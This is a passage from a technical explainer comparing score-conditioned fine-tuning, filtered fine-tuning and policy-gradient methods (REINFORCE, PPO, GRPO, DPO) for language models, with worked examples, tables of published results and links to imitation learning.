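Because the same parameters are used for every score, the model can learn from low-scoring answers what they have in common with good ones, such as grammar or the rules of a game. Chen and colleagues tested the value of this by comparing their model, the Decision Transformer, with plain imitation of the highest-scoring part of the data. On simulated robot tasks with plentiful data, the two performed almost equally, with average scores of 56.1 for the Decision Transformer and 56.7 for imitating the top 10%. On four Atari games with only 1% of the recorded play, the Decision Transformer beat every version of plain imitation in three. In Breakout it scored 267.5, compared with 138.9 for imitating all the data without labels and 28.5 for imitating the top 10%. The Breakout scores varied widely over three runs, but the pattern makes sense because filtering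 a small dataset leaves little to learn from.

Lu and colleagues made a similar comparison with Quark. When they trained on only the top band instead of all the bands, the chance of a toxic continuation fell from 3.5% to 1.4%, but the text became much less fluent and the share of distinct word pairs dropped from 0.79 to 0.43. They suspected overfitting to the top band.

A single conditioned model can also produce text in every score band. This lets a user choose a level of humour or formality, but it also means that a model trained on labelled toxic text can produce toxic text on request. Lu and colleagues point out that a developer can delete the parameters for the low-band tokens before releasing a model, though they don't claim that this removes the behaviour completely.

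The behaviour also depends on whether the model responds to the label. According to *HelpSteer2* (2024), the original SteerLM training doesn't explicitly make answers match the requested ratings. SteerLM 2.0 addresses this by sampling several answers, using Bayes' rule to work out how likely each should be under the requested ratings, and training the model towards those probabilities. Conditioning also doesn't keep a model close to its starting point. In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024), the researchers' own version of SteerLM drifted far from the starting model and scored very poorly on fluency.

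### Asking for more than the data contain

A developer can ask a score-conditioned model for a 9 even if no answer in the training data scored above 7, whereas a filtered model has no target score to raise. Bayes' rule doesn't define the output distribution in this case, because P(9 | x) is zero, as is P(9 | x, y) for every answer y, and the formula gives 0/0. The output then depends on how the network generalises from the scores in its training data.

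Schmidhuber hoped the model would generalise usefully and suggested asking it for as much as twice the highest reward so far. Srivastava and colleagues were more cautious. For exploration, they requested rewards between the average of the best episodes and one standard deviation above it. For evaluation, they requested the average itself and capped requests at an estimate of the highest possible reward. Chen and colleagues found that requests above the best recorded score sometimes worked, as in the Atari game Seaquest. However, their model scored only 2.5 in Seaquest on a scale where a professional player scores 100, so scores well above those in the data were still possible.

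Even a score that does appear in the data can be too rare to learn from. Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, the average result falls short of the request by at most

ε (1/α + 2) H².

H is the number of steps, each worth at most 1 point, and ε is the largest chance that a step turns out differently from its usual result. α is the smallest share of episodes, from any starting situation, that achieve the requested total. If no step depends on chance, ε is 0 and the model achieves the requested total as long as α is above 0. Even then, a small α is a problem when data is limited. In one example, the number of episodes needed to learn the better first move grows as 10^(H/2), which is ten billion for a 20-step task.

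Part of the difficulty is that the label describes a whole episode. Suppose one recorded traveller goes quickly from home to the station and then gets lost, while another gets lost on the way to the station and then goes quickly to the office. The best route combines the first half of the first trip with the second half of the second, but the labels don't show which half of each trip was good. Methods that estimate the value of each situation can join the halves. Brandfonbrener and colleagues showed that score-conditioning can't do so in general, even with unlimited data. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this the central limitation of Decision Transformers, and researchers are still looking for remedies, as in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025).

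Quark avoids the problem of unseen scores by drawing new samples from the model as it trains. It never requests a score above the top band, but the new samples raise the scores in that band. This step accounts for much of Quark's effect. The chance of a toxic continuation was 3.5% with it, compared with 18.3% when Lu and colleagues drew the new samples from the original model instead.

### When luck decides the score

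Suppose an agent has two strategies and uses each half the time. The safe one always scores 5. The gamble scores 10 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, for an average of 1. Every episode that scored 10 was a gamble, so a model trained on these episodes and asked for a score of 10 will always gamble.

| Rule | Chance of playing safe | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| Request 10, or keep only 10s | 0 | 1.00 |
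| Weight by exp(r), β = 1 | 0.06 | 1.25 |
| Weight by raw score | 0.83 | 4.33 |
| Request 5 | 1.00 | 5.00 |

Asking the model for the best score produces worse results than those in the training data. Filtering fails in the same way, and exponential weighting does almost as badly because a score of 10 reached by luck gets about 150 times the weight of a score of 5 from a safe strategy. Raw-score weighting does better in this case because, averaged over many episodes, it weights each strategy by its average score. Policy-gradient training also optimizes the average score.

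Requesting 5 works only because the gamble never scores 5. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives an example in which a gamble can match the safe action's score. The safe action always earns 1, while the gamble earns 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average. One third of the episodes that earned 1 are gambles, so a model asked for 1 gambles a third of the time and earns −0.17 on average. More data doesn't help, because the model learns which actions came before a reward of 1, not which actions reliably produce it.

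Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a case in which no request gives the best result. Suppose an agent chooses a good action 10% of the time and a bad action the other 90%, and the good action succeeds 90% of the time while the bad one succeeds 10%. Each action then produces half of the successes, so a model asked for success chooses each half the time. It succeeds 50% of the time, compared with 18% in the data and a possible 90%. Training again on fresh samples from the new model would raise the good action's share to 90%. In the first gamble, repeated requests for 10 would change nothing, because the safe strategy never scores 10.

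The remedy is to label each episode with the average result of its behaviour instead of its own result. Schmidhuber had already suggested using expected rewards as labels in environments that involve chance. Paster and colleagues developed ESPER, which groups episodes by what the agent did and uses a second network to check that the groups carry no information about how chance events turned out. ESPER then bases each episode's label on its group's average. On three tasks involving chance, with scores scaled so that the best possible average is 1, ESPER scored 1.00 on a gambling task, 0.99 on Connect Four and 0.81 on the puzzle game 2048. Ordinary score-conditioning scored −0.02, 0.80 and 0.57.

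For language models, the size of this problem depends on the task. A reliable verifier always gives the same score to a given answer to a given prompt, so luck doesn't affect scores within a prompt. Luck does affect them when human raters are inconsistent, or when an agent depends on websites, tools or people that respond unpredictably. Luck also matters across prompts. If a model can't tell which of several similar questions a guess will get right, it learns to guess from the successful guesses, even when admitting uncertainty would have scored better on average.

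## Policy gradients and when they reduce to filtered fine-tuning

Policy-gradient training raises the average score directly. It estimates the gradient (written ∇), which lists how fast the average would change with each of the model's parameters, then moves all the parameters in the direction that raises the average. The score usually comes from outside the model, so no formula links it to the parameters. REINFORCE, an algorithm that Williams published in 1992, estimates the gradient without such a formula.

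### The REINFORCE gradient

For one prompt, the expected reward is the sum, over all possible answers, of each answer's probability times its reward:

J = Σ π(y | x) r(y).

Changing the parameters changes the probabilities but not the reward of any particular answer, so ∇J = Σ r(y) ∇π(y | x). There are far too many possible answers to compute this sum. However, calculus gives ∇ log π = ∇π / π, and substituting π ∇ log π for ∇π turns the sum into

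∇J = Σ π(y | x) r(y) ∇ log π(y | x).

This is an average over the model's own answers, so a developer can estimate it by sampling. Davis and Recht (2025) point out in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that ∇ log π is also the direction that supervised fine-tuning follows. REINFORCE samples an answer, computes the supervised gradient for it and multiplies that gradient by the reward. The two updates differ only in this weight and in where the answer comes from.

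Raw rewards make this estimate noisy. In the four-answer example, all the scores (2, 5, 7 and 7) are positive, so REINFORCE raises the probability of whichever answer it samples, even A. A loses probability only because the better answers get larger increases when they appear, and a small batch may not contain them. The usual fix is to subtract a baseline b from every reward and use the advantage, r − b, as the weight. With the average score of 3.9 as the baseline, A's advantage is −1.9, so sampling A immediately lowers its probability.

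The baseline b doesn't change the expected gradient. The average of ∇ log π over the model's own answers is Σ π ∇ log π = Σ ∇π, which is the gradient of the total probability. That total is always 1, so its gradient is zero, and multiplying by b leaves it zero.

Negative advantages act as negative weights, which would leave a supervised loss without a lower bound. On-policy sampling limits this problem because once training has made a bad answer very unlikely, the model almost never produces it, and the answer stops contributing to the update.

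### PPO's ratio and clipping

Generating answers is slow, so developers want to take several gradient steps on each batch. After one step, though, the batch comes from a slightly older model. PPO corrects for this with the ratio

u = π(token) / π_old(token),

where π_old is the model that produced the batch. If the current model produces a token twice as often as the old one did, the token counts twice. Ratios for whole answers would be unstable, because they multiply across tokens. If every token of a 500-token answer becomes 1% more likely, the answer as a whole becomes about 145 times as likely. PPO therefore treats each token separately and limits how much it can gain from any change. For a token with advantage A, it maximises

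min(u A, clip(u, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A),

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it. Take ε = 0.2 and a token whose old probability was 0.10. If its advantage is positive, raising the probability beyond 0.12 gains nothing more. If its advantage is negative, lowering it below 0.08 gains nothing more. The minimum keeps the gradient for tokens that have moved the wrong way, so later steps can still correct them.

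RLHF adds the KL penalty, usually by subtracting β log(π/π₀) from the reward, where π₀ is the model at the start of reinforcement learning. Averaged over the model's answers, this term equals β times the model's KL divergence from π₀. The penalty limits the model's total drift over the run, while clipping limits how far it moves on one batch.

PPO takes its baseline from a value model, a second network that predicts the reward still to come at each token. This network is often as large as the language model.

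### GRPO's group normalisation

DeepSeek introduced GRPO in 2024 to do without the value model. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and computes each answer's advantage from the group's own rewards:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

GRPO gives every token in an answer that answer's advantage. It keeps PPO's probability ratio and clipping. It moves the KL penalty from the reward into the loss, as Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026) explain in *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?*

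Suppose a verifier marks 2 of 8 answers correct. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433, so each correct answer gets a weight of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73 and each incorrect one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. Filtering gives correct answers a weight of 1 and incorrect ones a weight of 0.

| Correct answers out of 8 | GRPO, correct | GRPO, incorrect | Filtering, correct | Filtering, incorrect |
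|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 1 | – |

GRPO gives the most weight per answer to the rarer outcome in a group. It gets no training signal from a group in which every answer is correct, whereas filtering still trains on all eight answers.

### The equivalence, premise by premise

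These weights look quite different, yet under four premises REINFORCE and filtered fine-tuning make the same update, apart from its size.

1. The score is binary. REINFORCE without a baseline then multiplies a correct answer's gradient by 1 and an incorrect answer's by 0, as filtering does.
2. Each answer has one score, which applies to all its tokens. Both methods then raise or ignore the answer as a whole.
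3. The answers are on-policy. The training data then come from the distribution over which REINFORCE takes its average, and no ratio is needed.
4. The developer takes a single gradient step before sampling again. Otherwise the third premise fails from the second step onwards.

Suppose K of the M answers to a prompt are correct. REINFORCE and supervised training on the correct answers both add up the supervised gradients of those K answers, but REINFORCE divides the sum by M and supervised training divides it by K. The incorrect answers add nothing to the sum, so dropping them leaves REINFORCE's gradient unchanged.

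A baseline b complicates this by giving failures a weight of −b. Let P be the probability that the model answers the prompt correctly. The average of ∇ log π is ∇P/P over correct answers and −∇P/(1 − P) over incorrect ones. Correct answers therefore contribute (1 − b)∇P to the expected gradient and incorrect ones contribute b∇P, for a total of ∇P. Dropping the failures multiplies the expected gradient by 1 − b but doesn't change its direction for any one prompt. Including them can still make a gradient estimate from a small batch less noisy.

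### How much each prompt counts

When a batch contains many prompts, the size of each prompt's update determines how much that prompt influences the total. Averaging over the kept answers gives ∇P/P, which is the gradient of log P. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves this and builds a training method on it. REINFORCE follows the gradient of P itself. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which for a binary reward is √(P(1 − P)) in a large group. Davis and Recht show that GRPO then follows the gradient of 2 arcsin √P.

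The table gives the number by which each rule multiplies ∇P.

| Rule | Quantity it raises | P = 0.1 | P = 0.5 | P = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over kept answers | log P | 10 | 2 | 1.11 |
| REINFORCE | P | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 2 arcsin √P | 3.33 | 2 | 3.33 |
| GRPO with failures dropped | arcsin √P + √(P(1 − P)) | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |

Averaging over kept answers makes the multiplier nine times as large for a prompt that the model solves 10% of the time as for one it solves 90% of the time. REINFORCE and GRPO give both prompts the same multiplier. Dropping the failures from GRPO also shifts its emphasis to hard prompts, because in a group with mostly correct answers, each failure has more weight than each correct answer.

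The gradient of P is itself small when P is near 0 or 1. If a single parameter sets the log odds of success, ∇P is P(1 − P). At P = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the whole update is then 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for averaging over kept answers; 0.09, 0.25 and 0.09 for REINFORCE; and 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3 for GRPO. In this simple model, REINFORCE learns slowly on hard prompts even when it samples a success.

Filtered fine-tuning can follow either objective, depending on how the developer assembles the data. If the developer pools all the kept answers with equal weight, each prompt counts in proportion to its number of successes, and the update follows P, as in REINFORCE. If each prompt with a success contributes one correct answer, the update approximately follows log P. A cap on the answers kept per prompt, such as the limit of 10 in ReST-EM, falls between the two.

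The log P objective is also connected to pass@k through the standard series log P = −Σ (1 − P)ᵏ/k, where (1 − P)ᵏ is the chance that k attempts all fail. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the gradient of log P is therefore the gradient of pass@1, plus half that of pass@2, plus a third that of pass@3, and so on. REINFORCE follows only the gradient of pass@1.

These results assume many samples. When none of N answers is correct, there are no kept answers to average and the developer skips the prompt. *ANCORA* (2026) notes that this multiplies the expected gradient by 1 − (1 − P)ᴺ, the chance of at least one success. With eight answers, this reduces the 1/P multiplier from 10 to 5.7 at P = 0.1 and from 100 to 7.7 at P = 0.01, and the result can never exceed 8. GRPO's multiplier is also weaker in a small group. For eight answers, Davis and Recht's formula gives 2.3 at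 P = 0.1 and 0.9, and 1.9 at P = 0.5. *SERA* (2026) finds that subtracting the group mean from the rewards before dividing by it lowers the exponent in the success term from N to N − 1, and proposes giving a larger share of the samples to prompts with low success rates.

A developer can also target log P exactly by sampling until a fixed number of correct answers appears, though a prompt with P = 0.01 takes an average of 100 attempts per correct answer. If a model never produces a correct answer and nobody supplies one, no weighting of its samples will help.

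Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer any of these objectives to P. All of them rise with P, so for a single prompt they rank models in the same order, and a sufficiently flexible model would maximise all of them by answering every prompt correctly. Actual models share parameters across prompts and their training stops early, so the weighting can still affect which prompts they learn to solve.

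### What changes when a premise fails

With graded scores, the two methods can push the same answer in opposite directions. Suppose a model has one adjustable number, or logit, for each of the four answers, and computes the probabilities by exponentiating the logits and rescaling the results to sum to 1. REINFORCE's expected push on each logit is the answer's probability times (its score minus the average score).

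| Answer | Probability | Score | Push with graded scores | Push when only 7s count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 2 | −0.950 | −0.10 |
| B | 0.30 | 5 | +0.330 | −0.06 |
| C | 0.15 | 7 | +0.465 | +0.12 |
| D | 0.05 | 7 | +0.155 | +0.04 |

Answer B scores above the model's average, so REINFORCE with graded scores raises its probability, while fine-tuning only on answers that score 7 lowers it. Score-weighted fine-tuning with w(r) = r is the supervised counterpart of REINFORCE here, and its on-policy update is identical as long as no score is negative.

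The assumption of one score per answer fails when tokens within an answer get different advantages. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes text generation as a series of decisions. The situation is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and each action leads to exactly one new situation. PPO's value model can use this structure to give a promising opening a positive advantage even if a later mistake ruins the answer. A filter on whole answers can't do this, but a supervised method that weights each step can.

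Answers from another source violate the on-policy assumption, even if they are all correct. The supervised gradient for an answer y* doesn't depend on how often the model would produce it. *GFT* (2026) rewrites this gradient as an average over the model's own samples, which requires dividing by the model's probability of producing y*. Supervised training on outside data is therefore equivalent to a policy gradient in which y* has a reward of 1/π(y* | x) and every other answer has a reward of 0. An answer with a probability of 0.001 has an implied reward of 1,000, compared with 2 for an answer with a probability of 0.5. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) compares the two gradients and uses this view to propose a correction to the implied reward.

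When a developer trains for many epochs on one batch, the model approaches a fixed target. If only 7s count, that target keeps C and D in their starting ratio of 3 to 1. If the developer instead samples again after every step, the ratio grows beyond 3 to 1, because C appears three times as often as D and its logit rises three times as fast. The same happens in filtered fine-tuning if the developer resamples after every step, so the difference comes from the number of steps per batch, not from whether the method counts as reinforcement learning.

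### Failed answers from an older model

Reusing old samples is most dangerous when some of them have negative weights. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) considers training on a fixed set of samples with rewards of +1 for correct answers and −1 for incorrect ones, and no importance ratio. The loss then has no lower bound, because incorrect answers stay in the set however unlikely they become, and making them even less likely always lowers the loss further.

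The test used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The model wrote 16 solutions to each GSM8K training problem, and a program checked the final answers. The model was then trained on these solutions once with each method, without a KL penalty. Plain REINFORCE improved at first and then collapsed. By the end, most of its outputs didn't contain an answer in the required form. PPO made little progress because most tokens soon left the clipping range and stopped contributing to the gradient.

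Le Roux and colleagues' own method, TOPR, weights correct and incorrect answers differently. A correct answer gets the ordinary supervised weight of 1, however unlikely it has become. An incorrect answer gets a weight of −π/μ or −1, whichever is closer to zero, where π is the answer's probability under the model being trained and μ is its probability under the model that wrote it. This weight approaches zero as training makes the incorrect answer less likely. They proved that the loss then has a lower bound, and that keeping the weight's magnitude above any fixed positive minimum would remove that bound.

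TOPR was the most accurate of the methods in this test. Training on the correct answers alone was stable but reached substantially lower accuracy. On new data, the TOPR model left fewer problems with few or no correct solutions. The cap of 1 matters less than the ratio itself, because an uncapped ratio did equally well in the default set-up. With the share of failures raised to 60% and much larger gradient steps allowed, the uncapped version harmed the model and TOPR still improved it.

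Baselines also work differently off-policy. The average of ∇ log π over another model's answers isn't zero, so subtracting a constant from the reward changes the expected update. In plain off-policy REINFORCE, a positive baseline pushes the trained model away from the model that generated the data, and a negative one pulls it toward that model. If failures have a reward of −1, a baseline of −1 gives them zero weight, which reduces the method to filtered fine-tuning.

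The baseline thus sets the relative weight of successes and failures. If half the answers are correct, a baseline of 0.8 changes the rewards from +1 and −1 to +0.2 and −1.8, and the correct answers carry 10% of the weight. TOPR did best on both GSM8K and MATH when correct answers carried 10% to 20% of the weight. Over several rounds on GSM8K, keeping one correct answer per problem and filling the rest of the set with failures gave 79.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for random sampling. This method did less well in early rounds on MATH, where correct answers were scarce.

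### Whether GRPO is filtered fine-tuning

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, argue that GRPO, as developers use it with verifiers, reduces to filtered fine-tuning. Their derivation has four steps:

1. Remove the KL penalty, on the grounds that earlier studies found it had little effect.
2. Assume that every ratio stays within the clipping range, so clipping never applies.
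3. Move the advantage outside the sum over tokens, since all the tokens in an answer share it.
4. Split the sum into correct answers, which have one positive weight per prompt, and incorrect answers, which have one negative weight.

The result is a weighted supervised update on both groups. To test it, the researchers replaced GRPO's weights with equal weights, raising the log-likelihood of correct answers and lowering that of incorrect ones. They compared the two methods on GSM8K and on Countdown, a puzzle where the model combines given numbers to reach a target. A program checked all the answers. The table gives test accuracy, in percent, for two Qwen2.5 models.

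| Training | 0.5B, GSM8K | 0.5B, Countdown | 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5B, Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 55.9 | 37.7 | 78.2 | 71.4 |
| GRPO without the KL penalty | 55.2 | 42.4 | 76.9 | 70.8 |
| Correct answers only | 51.7 | 44.0 | 75.0 | 53.6 |
| Incorrect answers only | 55.3 | 0.0 | 76.0 | 0.0 |
| Both, with equal weights | 55.7 | 37.9 | 76.4 | 65.9 |

Training on both correct and incorrect answers scored close to GRPO on GSM8K, including with larger models. It reached 83.7% against GRPO's 82.4% with a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and 91.5% against 92.1% with Qwen3-8B. On Countdown, the scores were further apart. Training on correct answers alone, as filtered fine-tuning normally does, trailed GRPO by 18 points with the larger Qwen2.5 model and beat it by 6 with the smaller one.

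The variant that matches GRPO gives failures a negative weight, so it isn't score-guided fine-tuning. It is closer to REINFORCE with rewards of +1 and −1. In expectation, its correct and incorrect answers each contribute ∇P, for a total of 2∇P. The experiment is good evidence that GRPO's standard-deviation normalization and KL penalty made little difference on these tasks, but it doesn't show that imitating successes is enough.

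With one score spread evenly over an answer, GRPO does not identify which steps were good, so Samineni and colleagues attribute its value to sampling from the current model and checking the results. Longer output after reinforcement learning is not necessarily a sign of better reasoning, because they also trace it to how GRPO penalizes wrong answers. GRPO divides each answer's advantage by its length, so a long wrong answer gets a smaller penalty per token than a short one. On Countdown, wrong answers grew much longer under both GRPO and the equal-weight variant, but not under training on correct answers alone.

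Carrino and colleagues removed parts of GRPO one at a time, training three small models on 1,800 GSM8K problems with a verifier and a small bonus for correct format. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on five English maths tests.

| Training | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama 3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 25.6 | 37.3 | 20.1 |
| GRPO, positive advantages only | 17.0 | 35.7 | 19.8 |
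| GRPO without ratio and clipping | 26.5 | 38.3 | 20.2 |

Removing the ratio and clipping did not hurt performance, as expected from the equivalence argument for fresh samples. The paper also concludes that negative feedback is essential, but only the smallest model's results strongly support this. That model ended up worse than before training (19.8%), while the other two lost 1.6 and 0.3 points relative to GRPO. In expectation, dropping the failures changes only the multiplier for each prompt. A large loss must therefore come from the resulting shift towards hard prompts, from noise in small groups or from reusing samples, but these experiments don't separate the three effects.

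### Supervised training as a lower bound

*Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) shows that supervised training on selected answers maximises the lower bound on expected reward described earlier. This connects the two families without limiting the result to a single step. Zhu and colleagues based their proof on this work.

The bound is exact when the model is the one that produced the data, so any rise in the bound from that point guarantees at least as large a rise in expected reward. Filtered fine-tuning starts with this guarantee only when the model trains on its own answers, because a model trained on answers from another source already differs from that source at the start, and the bound may be loose there.

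Qin and Springenberg also propose an importance-weighted variant with a tighter bound. It multiplies each kept answer's loss by q/π₀, where π₀ is the distribution the answers came from and q is a distribution the developer chooses. If q is π₀, every weight is 1 and the method is filtered fine-tuning. If q always matches the current model, the bound is exact and its gradient is the REINFORCE gradient with the ratio q/π₀ included. Choices in between give up some of the stability of supervised training to match the reinforcement learning objective more closely.

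Supervised fine-tuning can also borrow techniques from reinforcement learning. In *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) treat the supervised loss as a policy gradient whose advantage is always 1, and add PPO's probability ratio and clipping to it. They don't count the result as reinforcement learning, because the answers still come from a fixed dataset.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

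Without a penalty, maximising expected reward doesn't determine a single model. In the four-answer example, any division of probability between C and D gives an average score of 7. The KL penalty selects one division, and a short calculation shows which. The usual RLHF objective is

E[r] − β KL(π‖π₀) = E[r − β log(π/π₀)],

where E is an average over answers from π. Now define

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(y)/β) / Z(x),

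where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logs gives r = β log(π*/π₀) + β log Z, and substituting this for r turns the objective into

β log Z − β KL(π‖π*).

The first term doesn't depend on the model being trained. The second is at most zero, and equals zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the unique optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for agents that act over many steps.

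The table shows the optimum for the four answers at different values of β.

| β | A | B | C | D | Average score | KL from the start (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 4.74 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.14 | 5.79 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 6.60 | 1.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.73 | 0.24 | 6.95 | 1.47 |
| Approaching 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 7.00 | 1.61 |

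As the penalty weight β falls, the optimum approaches the filtered distribution. With a binary verifier, the optimum multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β). For a prompt where the probability of a correct answer is P = 0.2, this raises P to 0.40 at β = 1 and to 0.97 at β = 0.2.

Exponentially weighted fine-tuning has the same target as RLHF, π*, but minimises a different divergence. RLHF minimises KL(π‖π*), using samples from the model in training, while weighted fine-tuning minimises KL(π*‖π), using samples from π₀. If the model can represent π* exactly and training finds it, both methods produce π*. Otherwise, RLHF avoids answers that π* makes unlikely, while weighted fine-tuning pushes the model to give some probability to every answer that π* makes likely. Weighted fine-tuning also depends on π₀ producing the good answers. An answer that π₀ produces once in a million attempts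 will probably not appear in the data, whereas policy-gradient training can make it more common in stages if intermediate answers earn partial scores.

### The score as evidence

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak et al., 2022) interprets the formula for π* as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of the evidence and rescales. Here π₀ is the prior over answers, exp(r/β) is the likelihood and π* is the posterior. The starting model gives C half the probability of B. C's score is 2 points higher, so at β = 1 its likelihood term is e² ≈ 7.4 times as large as B's, and C becomes 3.7 times as probable as B under π*.

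In this interpretation, β determines how strongly the score counts as evidence. A large β leaves the prior almost unchanged. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) explains that as β approaches zero, the model treats the reward as absolute truth. Besides keeping training stable, the penalty therefore retains the pretrained model's information about how plausible a text is, which the reward alone doesn't measure. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) makes the same case and presents RLHF as variational inference, a standard way to approximate a posterior by minimising a KL divergence.

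The interpretation describes the optimum, but a training run may stop well short of it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* adds that, in practice, an explicit KL penalty often differs little from stopping early at the same KL divergence.

### DPO, a neighbour that learns from pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the formula for π* to avoid both the reward model and sampling during training. Rearranging the formula gives each answer's reward as β log(π*/π₀) + β log Z. For two answers to the same prompt, the β log Z terms cancel, so the difference in reward depends only on the probabilities. A reward model turns this difference into the log odds that a labeler prefers one answer. DPO makes the same prediction directly from the language model, and its loss for a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l is

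−log σ(β log[π(w)/π₀(w)] − β log[π(l)/π₀(l)]),

where σ converts log odds into a probability. Training needs only a fixed set of compared pairs.

Like supervised fine-tuning, DPO trains on stored text, but it also lowers the relative probability of rejected answers, which no non-negative weighting can do directly. Le Roux and colleagues note that the DPO objective can improve while the preferred answer loses probability, as long as the rejected one loses more. With β = 1, if the preferred answer falls from 0.10 to 0.08 and the rejected one from 0.10 to 0.02, the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.22. The lost probability goes to answers that nobody compared.

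## Imitation learning and whose answers are imitated

The lower bound on expected reward makes filtered fine-tuning look like approximate reinforcement learning. Researchers who train robots and game-playing agents have another name for much the same procedure. In imitation learning, a model learns a task by copying a demonstrator and receives no reward of its own. Behavioural cloning, the simplest version, treats a record of the demonstrator's choices as an ordinary supervised dataset. Each example pairs a situation s with the action a that the demonstrator took, and training minimises the average of

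loss = −log π(a | s).

If the situation is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token, the imitation loss is the supervised loss of a language model. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), a paper on training agents from recorded games of StarCraft II, points out the similarity, and *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes both pretraining and supervised fine-tuning as mainly imitation learning. The demonstrator can also be a program. In *LM-GRASP* (2026), it is a search procedure that finds good orders for a list of jobs, and the model learns to reproduce those orders one job at a time.

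A well-known weakness of cloning is that the training data cover only the situations the demonstrator reached, while the model's own mistakes lead it into others once it acts alone. If it makes a fatal mistake on 1% of steps, it completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning and Bandits for Speech and Language Processing* (2022) calls this mismatch distribution shift and describes a remedy, DAgger (dataset aggregation), which adds examples from situations the model reaches.

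Tencent used DAgger to teach indoor navigation to *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a vision-language model for robots. A program that always took the shortest path supplied the first demonstrations. The partly trained model then attempted the same routes, with the program choosing more of the moves as each attempt went on. The program was choosing half the moves by the time the agent had taken as many steps as the route should need. The dataset recorded the program's move at every position, even if the model had just made a different one. The model therefore helped determine which situations appeared in the data, but all the actions to copy came from the program.

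### Whether filtered fine-tuning is imitation

Filtered fine-tuning has the same loss as behavioural cloning. The data stay fixed while the model trains on them, and the score doesn't appear in the update, so an answer that barely passed the threshold counts as much as the best one. The imitation literature calls this combination "filtered behavioural cloning", which means copying only the best part of a dataset. *Distilling LLMs' Decomposition Abilities into Compact Language Models* (2024) tests it on language models, and Chen and colleagues used the same method to imitate the top 10% of recorded episodes. *AlphaStar Unplugged* first cloned all the games, then fine-tuned on top-tier ones, because filtering from the start left fewer games to generalise from.

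Copying alone can make a model better than its demonstrator, despite the objection that it shouldn't. If the demonstrator's mistakes are scattered, a student that always takes its most probable action can avoid many of them. The objection appears in an experiment that *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Flan-T5, a 780-million-parameter model, to walk to a named object in a simulated world, and it succeeded in 81% of tests. They expected a second copy of Flan-T5 that imitated the trained one to do equally well or worse, partly because the demonstrator's random choices put misleading moves into the data.

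Selecting which answers to imitate removes the limit. In the four-answer example, a model that clones all of its own answers keeps its average score of 3.90, but one that clones only its answers scoring 7 reaches an average of 7.00. Selection can also combine answers from different models. Suppose one model solves 80% of algebra problems and 20% of geometry problems, and another does the reverse. On an equal mixture, each is right half the time. A verifier can select only their correct solutions for a training set, and a student that learned this set perfectly would beat both models on the training problems. Its performance on new problems would depend on how it generalised.

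Filtered fine-tuning trains the student to imitate answers, but the improvement over the demonstrator comes from the score, which the developer uses beforehand to select those answers. Calling the method imitation is accurate as long as the description includes this selection. What the student learns can come from the model or person that wrote the answers, or from the rule used to choose among them.

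### People and the starting model as sources

Human demonstrations can contain behaviour that the model would rarely or never produce. InstructGPT's first training step used answers written by contractors to show a model trained to continue text how to follow instructions. Such demonstrations are expensive to collect, and their quality suffers on tasks that people do poorly.

Answers from the starting model are easy to produce, and they contain only situations the model reached by itself, which avoids much of the distribution shift. STaR, RFT and ReST-EM all use them. Training on them can only make the model's existing successes more common, though those successes may vary more than a few samples suggest. In *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models*, RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026) had the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 solve GSM8K problems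 in up to 64 ways, each following a problem-solving approach inspired by the mathematician George Pólya. The model wrote 128 answers for each problem and approach. A verifier removed the wrong ones, and a reward model picked the answer that best followed the approach.

Fine-tuning on these answers changed little by itself. Average pass@1 on six maths tests rose from 11.1% to 11.5% after training with 64 solutions per problem. The benefit appeared when the researchers then applied GRPO with a verifier. Depending on the test, pass@64 was 2.26% to 6.55% higher than with GRPO alone.

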